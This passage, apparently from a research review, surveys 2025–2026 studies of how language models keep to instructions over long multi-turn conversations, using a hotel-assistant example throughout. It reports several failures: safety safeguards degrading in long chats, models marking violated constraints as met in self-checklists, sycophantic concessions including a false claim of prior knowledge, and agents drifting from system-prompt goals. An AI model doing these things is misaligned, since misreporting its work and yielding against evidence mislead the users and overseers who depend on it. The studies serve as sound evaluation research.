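In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.3 points. The filler had as many characters and turns as the real history, so the session's content, not just its length, caused the shift. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects. The shift was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. It persisted when the software condensed the history to save space, which happened 169 times across the sessions. This, too, looks more like an early change that persists than a slow accumulation.

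The size of the shift is much less certain than its timing. Ding and colleagues had judges from five model families score the full set of sessions, and even the direction of the average shift varied by judge, though the judges agreed on which of the four models compared shifted more. Newer models also differed from one another. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

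A model does no harm by saying it likes Python, and no system prompt in this test prohibited this. But in chats without tools, real conversation histories also made four Anthropic models more likely to break an instruction to output a single command with nothing before it. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote much longer replies. Newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly despite the history.

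### Safeguards in long conversations

The same problem can affect rules that developers train into a model. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions, as "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned an intention to die, but give an answer that went against its safeguards after many messages. The model isn't retrained during a conversation, so its behaviour degrades in response to the long history. Fading attention to a system prompt can't fully explain this, because a trained safeguard need not appear in the text that the model reads.

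The Decoder later reported that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable even in longer and more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described further updates for cases where signs of risk emerge only gradually. Capping the length of chats, as Microsoft did with Bing, would not help a model recognise such cases, because detecting the risk requires the earlier messages.

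## When users push, object or change their minds

SEQUOR's simulated users never react to what the model writes, whereas real users ask for improvements, dispute answers and reverse earlier requests. A model has to keep following its instructions when users push back, while still giving way to those who are right or have changed their minds.

### Reciting a constraint while breaking it

Users can push a model away from its instructions without asking it to break any. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this with DriftBench, a set of 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief has an objective, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. One is for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks in US counties, excluding counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Seven models turned the briefs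 into research proposals in 2,116 runs under four conditions.

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Single-shot | The model writes one proposal |
| Neutral | Six turns, in which the user mostly says "Continue." |
| Pressure | Six turns, in which the user wants more novelty, a clearer mechanism and an extra component |
| Checkpoint | The same pressure, plus two turns at which the model goes back over the brief |

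The system prompt tells the model to refuse any refinement that would violate a hard constraint, and to say so. This establishes in advance that the constraint takes priority over the refinement.

Kruthof also tested whether the models could still state the constraints. After each of the first five turns, the model received a copy of the conversation and was asked to reproduce the objective, constraints and banned moves word for word. This restatement probe was kept out of the main conversation. The "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of pressure runs in which the model got at least 80% of the last probe right, but a judge found that its final proposal did not fully meet every hard constraint. Two LLM judges scored all seven models.

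| Model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The two judges give different failure rates but similar estimates of the effect of pressure. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-5.4 scored adherence about half a point lower than Opus, both with and without pressure. With either judge, scores under pressure were about a third of a point below single-shot scores. Llama 3.3 70B did well against planted replies in Camassa and Shiller's trials but has the highest failure rate here when Opus is the judge, so resistance to copying and resistance to a demanding user seem to be separate abilities.

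Pressure doesn't explain the whole of these rates. Even in single-shot runs, 33% of proposals fell short on at least one constraint. The figure was 31% after six neutral turns and 53% after six turns of pressure. (For these figures GPT-5.4 judged Claude and Opus judged the rest.)

### Stretched and violated constraints

Most of the failures that Opus found were mild. It gave 91% of the knows-but-violates runs a score of 3, which means that the proposal stretched a constraint or handled it ambiguously. Scores below 3 indicate a clear violation. The share of runs that Opus scored below 3 rose from 0.6% in single-shot runs to 4.3% under pressure. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, the share rose from 3.6% to 26.6%.

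Human raters found more than twice as many violations as an LLM judge on the constraints that both labelled. Four volunteers, including Kruthof, rated 109 of the proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. They found at least one outright violation in 2 of 26 single-shot proposals (8%), 3 of 14 neutral ones (21%), 15 of 41 written under pressure (37%) and 10 of 28 with checkpoints (36%). These groups are small, and the raters differed widely. In one set of 55 proposals, the most lenient rater found 31 violations and the strictest found 86.

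The judge may have been more lenient because it also read the checklist at the end of each proposal, which the raters didn't see. The system prompt required this checklist, and the checklists included 229 constraints that the proposals had stretched or violated. Models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none.

In its first proposal for the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite excluded counties with fewer than 1,000 residents instead of 10,000. It repeated the wrong number in every later checklist and marked the requirement as met each time. But when asked for the brief's wording in the last probe, it answered 10,000. The model made the mistake at turn 1, before the user had applied any pressure, so this run is probably better evidence of a model copying its own earlier replies than of one giving in to a user.

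### What this says about forgetting

Losing the constraints doesn't explain why models broke them, because every answer to the last probe that wasn't cut off by a length limit passed the 80% mark. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of what the model could read at once, and the brief was always included. Conversation length can't explain much either, because six neutral turns did little harm overall. Flash-Lite fell short in 42% of its proposals at turn 1 and 79% at turn 2, right after the user first asked for something more novel. By turn 5 the figure had risen only to 87%.

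This rules out simple forgetting, but not a subtler kind in which a model can restate a constraint when a question draws attention to it, yet gives it too little weight while writing a proposal. Results from six turns also may not hold for fifty, where real forgetting could add to the effect of pressure.

Reminders had mixed results. Checkpoints lowered the knows-but-violates rate from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 76% to 72% for Flash-Lite and from 93% to 92% for Llama. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 99% to 87%, or from 100% to 55% in the few runs where a length limit hadn't cut off its final proposal. Kruthof also had a second model check each turn and name any constraint the proposal clearly violated. This lowered Flash-Lite's rate to 50% but made no detectable difference to the other three models tested.

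Under pressure, proposals failed to satisfy 26% of resource limits, such as budgets, but only 4% of prohibitions. The 26% comes from just seven constraints, but the difference makes sense, because a user who asks for one more component raises the cost of a study without calling for anything forbidden. At the hotel, a guest who keeps asking for more detail is much more likely to push the model past the 80-word limit than to get it to discuss other subjects.

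### Objections to an answer

Users also tell a model that it is wrong, and a model that then agrees with them against the evidence is sycophantic. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models 200 questions, with reasoning switched off, then had the user push a particular answer for three turns. The table shows how often the models had adopted that answer by the end.

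| What the user pushes | Adopted |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted by one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted by 4 to 16 clues together | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Models mostly held firm when they could check the claim. On the harder puzzles, they conceded in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably find the answer and in 35.5% when they couldn't solve the puzzle. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also tested with maximum reasoning, and in those tests they never adopted a wrong answer to a puzzle. Plain repetition won over the models in 15% of conversations, slightly more than emotional appeals or fallacies did. As in DriftBench, the first request had most of the effect,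 and 84% of the final concessions first appeared right after it.

These conversations had no system prompt, so they don't test how well models keep to a deployer's rules when users push back. The results suggest that a hotel assistant can hold to a written fee more easily than to a judgement, because it can look up rule 3 but can't look up whether the hotel would want the rule enforced after a death.

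### Good and bad suggestions

A model needs to hold firm when the user is wrong and change its answer when the user is right. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested both on 17 models with clinical questions. The model first chose between two options. At each later turn, the user named another option from the original question and asked whether the model would keep its answer or switch. In one version, the first two options included the correct answer, and every later suggestion was wrong. In another, the researchers removed the correct answer, so the model should have abstained by choosing "None of the above" and kept that answer.

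A third version measured flexibility by having the user suggest either the correct answer or another wrong one after the model had abstained once. The table gives results for five of the larger models on real cases from a medical journal.

| Model | Correct, all options at once | Correct, options one by one | Kept abstaining | Switched to a wrong answer | Switched to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
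| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 19.2% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.3% | 60.2% | 19.2% | 46.9% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 25.8% | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |

Most models did worse when the options arrived one by one. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell by an average of 16.4 points, or about 7.6 points without three Qwen3 models. Models were worse at continuing to abstain than at keeping a correct answer. The reported average loss of abstentions is 32 to 37 points, but that loss is measured against the models' accuracy on ordinary questions, which is a different task, so the shares in the table are safer to compare.

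Guo and colleagues define blind switching as accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. They think most of the models they tested tend to do this, but the term strictly fits only the three Qwen3 models and a few very small ones. The Qwen3 models accepted both kinds of suggestion about half the time, so they may have been choosing almost at random rather than deferring to the user. The other large models accepted right suggestions more often than wrong ones, but still accepted far too many wrong ones.

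How much this matters depends on how often users are right. If a share *q* of suggestions is correct, and a model accepts correct ones with probability *c* and wrong ones with probability *w*, then the share of its switches that lead to the correct answer is

*qc* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)*w*)

If one suggestion in five were correct, then based on the table, 54% of GPT-5.2's switches would be correct, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's and 20% of Qwen3 32B's. A model can accept 94% of correct suggestions and still be wrong most of the time when it switches.

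The user in this clinical test barely pushes and never claims that a suggestion is correct, but merely mentioning another answer may be enough to change the model's. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's objection from the alternative answer, and found that for short factual questions the alternative accounted for almost all of the effect. The models in the clinical test also had to answer immediately, without reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that small models without room to reason had one general tendency to change their answers, so suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. With room to reason, sycophancy and self-correction were separate tendencies. Telling one of these models, Qwen3-4B, not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

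### Drift inherited from another agent

An agent may resist pressure itself and still continue where a less resistant one left off. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to protect the environment. The researchers measured drift as

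½ − ½ × (*S* − *M*) / *T*

where *S* is the money in stocks that fit the system prompt's goal, *M* the money in stocks that work against it and *T* the total. The result is 0 for perfect adherence and 1 for complete drift.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models showed little or no drift. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally carried on drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version where the goal changed partway through. Some of the apparent drift came from a vague system prompt. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

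How often a model followed the system prompt in a direct conflict didn't predict these results well. When a user message stated the opposite goal, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it drifted easily after a takeover. The Gemini models usually followed the user over the system prompt.

The researchers also tested a change that the agent was supposed to accept. After 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions instead of profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, as they had in their earlier actions. This persistence was a failure here, though it looks like loyalty in the other test. The models may not have noticed the change, since nothing in the conversation mentioned it.

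In a second simulation, set in an emergency room, the system prompt told agents to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the agents to go by severity instead. Most of the recent models kept to the insurance rule and so received low drift scores. An agent that put the sickest patients first would have scored badly, because the score measures only how closely agents follow the system prompt, even though following it is hard to recommend in this case.

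### A stored profile and a user who disagrees

Many assistants keep notes about their users, which can be out of date or wrong. Koo, Kim and Lim (2026), in *I Know, but I Don't Know!*, put a profile of the user in the system prompt, then had the user contradict it. In one example, the profile says that the user likes to play with dolls, and the user says that he doesn't like it at all. The researchers sorted replies into those that adhered to the profile, those that sided with the user without question, which they called sycophantic, and those that wavered. If *a* is the share that adhered and *s* the share that sided with the user, the score is

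½ + ½ × (*a* − *s*)

| Model | Single message | With conversation history | With earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

A score of 0.5 means the model adhered as often as it sided with the user. Few replies wavered, so ChatGPT's score of 0.18 implies it sided with the user about 82% of the time. The models sided with the user more often when a contradiction appeared in the latest message than when it appeared earlier in the conversation, and most often when contradictions appeared in both places. All four models are old, so the exact scores matter less than how the researchers defined success.

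That definition is questionable, because what people say about whether they like dolls is usually more reliable than a stored profile. In the sycophantic sample reply, the assistant falsely claims to have known all along that the user disliked dolls. In the adhering one, it says it remembered the user liking them, which at least reveals the discrepancy. These examples suggest a fairer standard, under which a good reply would mention the old note and then accept the correction, but the score has no category for that.

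### Which instruction should win

A tester has to decide which instructions are still in force before calling a reply sycophantic or stubborn. *StateWise* (2026) does this by tracking each constraint that a user adds, amends or revokes. It keeps one list of active constraints and another of revoked or replaced ones, and a model fails if it drops an active constraint or goes back to following an old one. *DynaRev* (2026), a test for agents that browse the web, separates core constraints from preferences such as colour or price range, and lets the simulated user override only the preferences.

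Models don't always adjust when users change their minds, even when users are entitled to do so. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks, each given piece by piece. In one, a shopper is buying four bags, considers two, and then either switches to two or stays with four. The researchers scored only the final answer.

| What happens midway | Correct final answers |
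|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.4% |
| The user clarifies a requirement without changing it | 51.0% |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

Much of the loss came from the extra exchange itself. An accepted change lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points more than a clarification did, and a rejected change by 3.6 points more. About 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the change the user had just turned down. The models seem to have treated whatever came up in the conversation as still in effect, rather than deferring to the user, who had said no. After four rejected proposals, accuracy was 20.8 points below its original level, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of clarification. SEQUOR's models recovered when a user replaced a rule, but there the user stated the new rule outright and the old one didn't affect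 the content of a calculation. A hotel guest who asks about moving her stay and then decides against it may be more likely to get a wrong booking than one who never asked.

Whether a user may change an instruction also depends on who gave it. At the hotel, the guest revises their own request in some messages and challenges the hotel's terms in others.

| Message | Source of the earlier instruction | What should prevail |
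|---|---|---|
| "Forget the quiet room, we'd rather be near the lift." | The guest | The new request |
| "That's the third time I've asked. Waive the fee." | The hotel | Rule 3 |
| "Your website says 24 hours, not 48." | The hotel | The hotel's actual terms, once someone has checked them |
| "My father died this morning. Please cancel his room." | The hotel, without this case in mind | Unsettled |

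In the second case the assistant should keep the fee, but it can do so well or badly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) criticises tests that record only whether a model held its position, because they record the same result for a model that apologises while holding its position as for one that pushes back.

The last message is different because it gives a reason to waive the fee that whoever wrote the hotel's rules never considered. Training can teach a model to rank the hotel's rules above a guest's wishes, but that doesn't help if the hotel itself would want an exception. A tester also can't mark a waived fee as right or wrong until someone at the hotel has decided what should happen when a guest dies.

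## When the details arrive late

A guest asks the hotel assistant whether she can still cancel for free. It says yes, because cancellation is free until 48 hours before arrival. Two messages later she mentions that she arrives tomorrow, which makes the earlier answer wrong. To follow rule 3, the assistant now has to take back that answer and quote the fee.

The standard test of this situation comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took tasks with known answers and had a simulated user reveal the details of each task piece by piece. The paper won an award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and later researchers have often reused its tasks.

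### One task in several messages

Laban and colleagues call each piece a shard. One of their tasks is a school arithmetic problem about a boy named Jay, who wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long Jay will need to get ready, then supplies the other facts one message at a time.

Suppose the melting comes last. Until then, the sensible answer is 60/20 = 3 hours. Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, so the correct answer becomes

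60 / (20 − 8) = 60/12 = 5 hours

A model that restarts the calculation will easily get this right. A model that has already answered 3 hours may keep that answer or try to adjust it. It might reason that 24 snowballs melt over three hours and Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, which gives 4.2 hours. This answer looks careful but leaves out the melting during the extra 1.2 hours. The late detail changed the rate used in the first answer, so adding a step at the end doesn't work.

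GPT-4o-mini played the user. It was given all the shards and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best and rewording it. Whenever a reply contained a complete answer, software extracted and scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out. The best attempt counted, which favours sharded conversations, because a model that receives the whole task at once gets only one attempt. The researchers didn't tell the models that more details would follow, but adding such a hint to the system prompt raised scores by only about 1%.

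People do leave out details like this. In an experiment that Laban and colleagues cite, participants who had to convey fully specified tasks to a chatbot conveyed everything only 34% of the time. Still, the researchers emphasize that their simulation is a stress test, not a measure of ordinary use. The simulated user had always supplied everything by the last turn, whereas real users may never supply the missing fact.

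### What happened to the scores

The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original instruction, all the shards in one message as a bulleted list, and one shard per turn. This produced more than 200,000 conversations.

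In their introduction, Laban and colleagues say that average performance fell from 90% with complete instructions to 65% in sharded conversations. That is a loss of 25 points, or 28% of the starting score, but others usually quote a loss of 39%. The 39% comes from dividing each model's sharded score on each task by its score with complete instructions, which gives an average of 61%. Averaging the published scores directly gives a fall from about 66% to 40%. These averages are lower than those in the introduction because captions and summaries scored poorly even with complete instructions. The 90% and 65% are closer to the strongest models' scores on the four tasks with right and wrong answers, where GPT-4.1 fell from 94% to 63%. All of these scores are for models from early 2025.

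The bulleted list serves as a control. Models given the list kept 95.1% of their full scores, so splitting and rewording the instruction lost little information. Most of the loss must come from spreading the same information over several turns. Small models were more sensitive to the rewording and kept only 86–92% with the list.

Spreading a task over several turns does no harm if each message can be handled separately. When each message brought two more German sentences to translate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as with the whole document, because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of an earlier one. Similarly, a hotel guest can ask about parking, then breakfast, then the pool without changing the earlier answers. But a guest who mentions a wheelchair after choosing a room may need a different one, and is in Jay's position.

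The summaries also had to follow a standing rule, a limit of 300 words. Models largely kept to it when given complete instructions but often exceeded it in sharded conversations, and the researchers had to trim the summaries before scoring them. The assistant could exceed the hotel's 80-word limit in the same way if it keeps extending an earlier answer to fit each new detail.

### Good runs and bad runs

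The same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, because it picks each token partly at random. Laban and colleagues therefore looked at the spread of scores as well as the average. If *S* is the set of scores, from 0 to 100, that a model gets on repeated runs of one instruction, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

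Aptitude is how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is how far its worst runs fall below them. Both are averages over all instructions.

Two models with the same average score can differ widely in aptitude and unreliability. Suppose both succeed in 60% of runs on ten tasks. One always solves six tasks and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other solves nine of the tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

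| Model | Aptitude, full | Aptitude, sharded | Unreliability, full | Unreliability, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 59 | 49 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 66 | 22 | 48 |
| o3 | 79 | 68 | 21 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 71 | 14 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 71 | 13 | 50 |

Across all 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly keep their ability in sharded conversations but no longer show it reliably.

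This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds because of how the formulas work. When an answer can only be right or wrong, a model that solves a task in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 on that task, the same as a model that never fails. If a model drops from ten successes to three, its aptitude stays the same and only its unreliability rises. The small drop in aptitude therefore means that the models could usually still succeed, but not that they were likely to in a single conversation, which is all that someone using the hotel assistant gets.

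Reducing randomness helped only when the model had the complete instruction. At a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model pick the most likely token each time, GPT-4o's unreliability with full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains in practice even at zero, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

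### Answers given too early

A model that lacks a detail can ask for it, discuss the problem in general terms, or guess. On four of the six tasks, models mostly guessed from the first turn. On code and arithmetic, their behavior varied. Conversations on those two tasks scored 30.9 on average when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Models may answer early more often on tasks they find difficult, so this doesn't prove that early answers caused the failures.

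The answers are further evidence that models build on their guesses. Correct programs were 27% longer on average when the details arrived over several turns than when the instructions were complete from the start. In one conversation about calories, Llama 3.1 8B invented four pastries at the first turn. It updated its figures for them as the real details arrived, then gave a result for one of them, a mini blueberry muffin, instead of the total the user had asked for.

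Models were most likely to lose details from the middle of a conversation. When new documents arrived at each turn of the summary task, 20% of the citations at turn 8 were to documents from that turn, but only 8% were to those from turn 2 or turn 3. So at turn 14, a model may be more likely to overlook a guest's wheelchair if the guest mentioned it at turn 7 than if they mentioned it in the latest message.

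### Newer models

Models have improved modestly since 2025. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the average loss in accuracy fell from 39% to 33%. Some of the newer models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between full and sharded scores was .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B. Luna's gap was 29% smaller than that of GPT-4o, a much older model. Grok scored highest with complete instructions but had only the second-smallest gap, so a more capable model won't necessarily handle late details better.

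These gaps aren't comparable with the 39% because they are absolute differences, and because Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero and scored only the last reply. GPT-4o lost 19 points in their version but about 28 in the original test. Training aimed at the problem may achieve more than general progress has. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that such training raised Llama 3.1 8B's sharded accuracy from 44.7% to 71.7%.

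### Replaying conversations with the replies removed

If models get stuck on their own early guesses, deleting those guesses should help. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,973 finished conversations. They kept every user message, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final reply again.

The average score rose from .550 to .577. That gain of .027 is about a seventh of the average gap between full and sharded scores, so a model's own earlier replies explain only a small part of the overall loss. The small average gain combines large effects in both directions. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). Scores for calling software functions rose by .223, while scores for code fell by .133, perhaps because an unfinished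 program is useful to build on.

In 264 of the conversations, the researchers also repeated the neutral word until it was as long as the original reply. The improvement was almost identical, at .068 compared with .069, so shorter input doesn't explain the gain. Luck can't explain all of it either, because on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, emptying the replies raised the score by .358 more than rerunning them unchanged.

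To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction. They neutralised one earlier reply at a time, replayed the later user messages, and had the model answer them afresh. Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of these edits improved the result, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% made it worse. How close a reply was to the end of the conversation hardly predicted whether neutralising it would help.

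At least one edit helped in 63.7% of the conversations. On tasks with right and wrong answers, a single edit turned failure into success in 48.4%. These shares probably overstate how often one bad reply ruins a conversation, because the researchers had about six replies to try in each. If every rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, six reruns would produce at least one success in

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

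of conversations. A fairer estimate comes from the Qwen3-14B conversations, where the researchers compared each edit with a rerun that left the reply as it was. Edits still raised the score, by .085 on average, but only 57 of 219 did better than the plain rerun, and 35 did worse.

### The case for misunderstood intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that when a task arrives in pieces, models misread what the user wants rather than lose their ability. Guessing early is reasonable for a model whose training rewards helpfulness, but the guess fits an average user rather than the one who is typing. The model may also take the user's next piece of the task as approval of the guess.

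They split the problem into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = ∑ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

where the sum runs over everything the user might mean. The first factor is the model's skill at a clearly stated task, and the second is its skill at working out which task the user has in mind. In their view only the second suffers in a long conversation, and larger models can't fix it, because users leave out information that no model can recover from the conversation alone.

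Their remedy puts a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the whole conversation as one explicit request, and the assistant receives only that request. Another model derives general rules for the rewriting by comparing a few failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks. The table gives average scores on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

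| Model | Full | Sharded | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper reports 92.7% for GPT-5.2's full score, but its four task scores average 91.1%.) The mediator recovered about three-fifths of the loss for each model. With GPT-4o-mini, a system that stored facts from the conversation and looked them up later reached only 56.5%, and a summary reached 54.7%, so having the facts available was evidently not enough.

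These results show that the models could still do the tasks, but they don't establish that misread intent was the cause. By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the model has been given every detail, and models do almost as well with a list of the shards as with the original instruction. On the same four tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% with that list in the 2025 test, more than it scored with the mediator. The two figures come from different experiments, and the list has cleaner wording than the simulated user's messages. Still, if a model needed to learn a user's habits before it could understand the request, it shouldn't do so well with a plain list.

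The mediator also gathers scattered details into one message and keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier replies. One of the mediator's sample rules is to ignore what the AI said. Liu and colleagues ran no test that separates the effects of these two changes from the effect of better understanding of intent.

In their replay experiments, Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed and fixed half of the failures by changing only the replies, so unclear messages can't be the whole problem. But removing the replies made code worse on average, whereas the mediator raised GPT-5.2's score on code from 39.4% to 69.1%. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that gathering the details into one request helps in a way that deleting old guesses doesn't.

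Liu and colleagues also argue that scale can't help, because performance falls by a constant 60% or so in models of every size. That figure appears to be the share of performance that models kept in the 2025 test, not the share they lost, and it varied from 50% to 66% between models. In their own experiment, large losses remained even when they revealed the shards in a logical order, so a confusing order can't have been the main cause.

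### Assistants that look things up

A real hotel assistant would probably search the hotel's documents before answering, and late details affect that search too. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models with seven search methods on 750 questions that each require several linked facts. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations and scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. Scores were 11.7% lower in sharded conversations than with the complete question when the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% lower when it used only the latest message. On its own, the hotel guest's "I arrive tomorrow" would not lead a search to the cancellation terms.

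Most of this loss came from rewording the question as a list of clues, a different cause from the one in the 2025 test. Averaged over the seven methods, the rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points out of 100. Spreading the clues over several turns recovered 0.6 points, because each turn triggered another search. Handa and Azad call the effect of the rewording being "lost in translation". It was worst for BM25, an older keyword-matching method, which found 45.6% of the relevant passages with the original question but only 18.6% with the list. Methods that first had a language model pick out names or keywords lost much less.

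Even when both versions of a question turned up all the relevant passages, the sharded version scored 11.6 points lower. The models often failed to combine facts that had arrived at different turns. As in the 2025 test, unreliability rose much more than aptitude fell. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both settings but still lost 5.4 points on average, while Gemma-4-31B, which ranked fifth with complete questions, lost 0.7.

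## How tests for unplanned turns are built and what they miss

Researchers mostly measure instruction following in conversations they set up themselves, and the setup determines which failures can appear. A multi-turn test has four parts: the user's messages, a set of rules for the assistant, a judge, and a scoring formula. The messages come from a script, a language model that plays the user, or real people. The judge, which can be a person, a language model or a small program, decides whether each reply follows the rules, and the formula turns these verdicts into a score. To test the hotel assistant, a researcher would have to invent guests, specify what the five rules require in each situation, choose a judge, and decide whether one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure.

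### Scripts and simulated users

A scripted test sends every model the same user messages. For SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues prepared all fifty of each user's questions before any model had replied, so no model could score higher because its user happened to ask easier questions. But a scripted user can't respond to what the model says. If a hotel assistant asks which night a guest means, the guest's next message may be about parking. SEQUOR avoids such breaks by using questions that don't depend on the replies, so it leaves out corrections and complaints.

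Real messages also become a script when researchers replay them. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) collected 2,437 conversations from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients. Five models were given the patients' questions from 238 of these conversations, one question at a time, with each model's own earlier answers in the history. The follow-up questions are real, but the patients wrote them after reading a physician's answer, not the model's. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so GPT-5 will sometimes have been asked about something it had just explained.

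A user simulator reacts to the assistant and can answer its questions, so the conversation stays coherent wherever it goes. But no two models then face the same conversation, and the results depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o serve simulated customers of an online shop and changed only the model that played the customers. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that updated its simulator between two tests could mistake the change in score for an improvement in its assistant.

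Simulators also do little beyond their instructions. Shim and colleagues got digressions and impatience from their simulator by instructing it to produce them. If the same person writes the hotel's system prompt and the simulator's instructions, a situation missing from one will probably be missing from the other.

### Errors over fifty turns

If a model handles each turn correctly with probability *p*, and the turns are independent, then a share *p*ⁿ of conversations with *n* turns will contain no error. For fifty turns,

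0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

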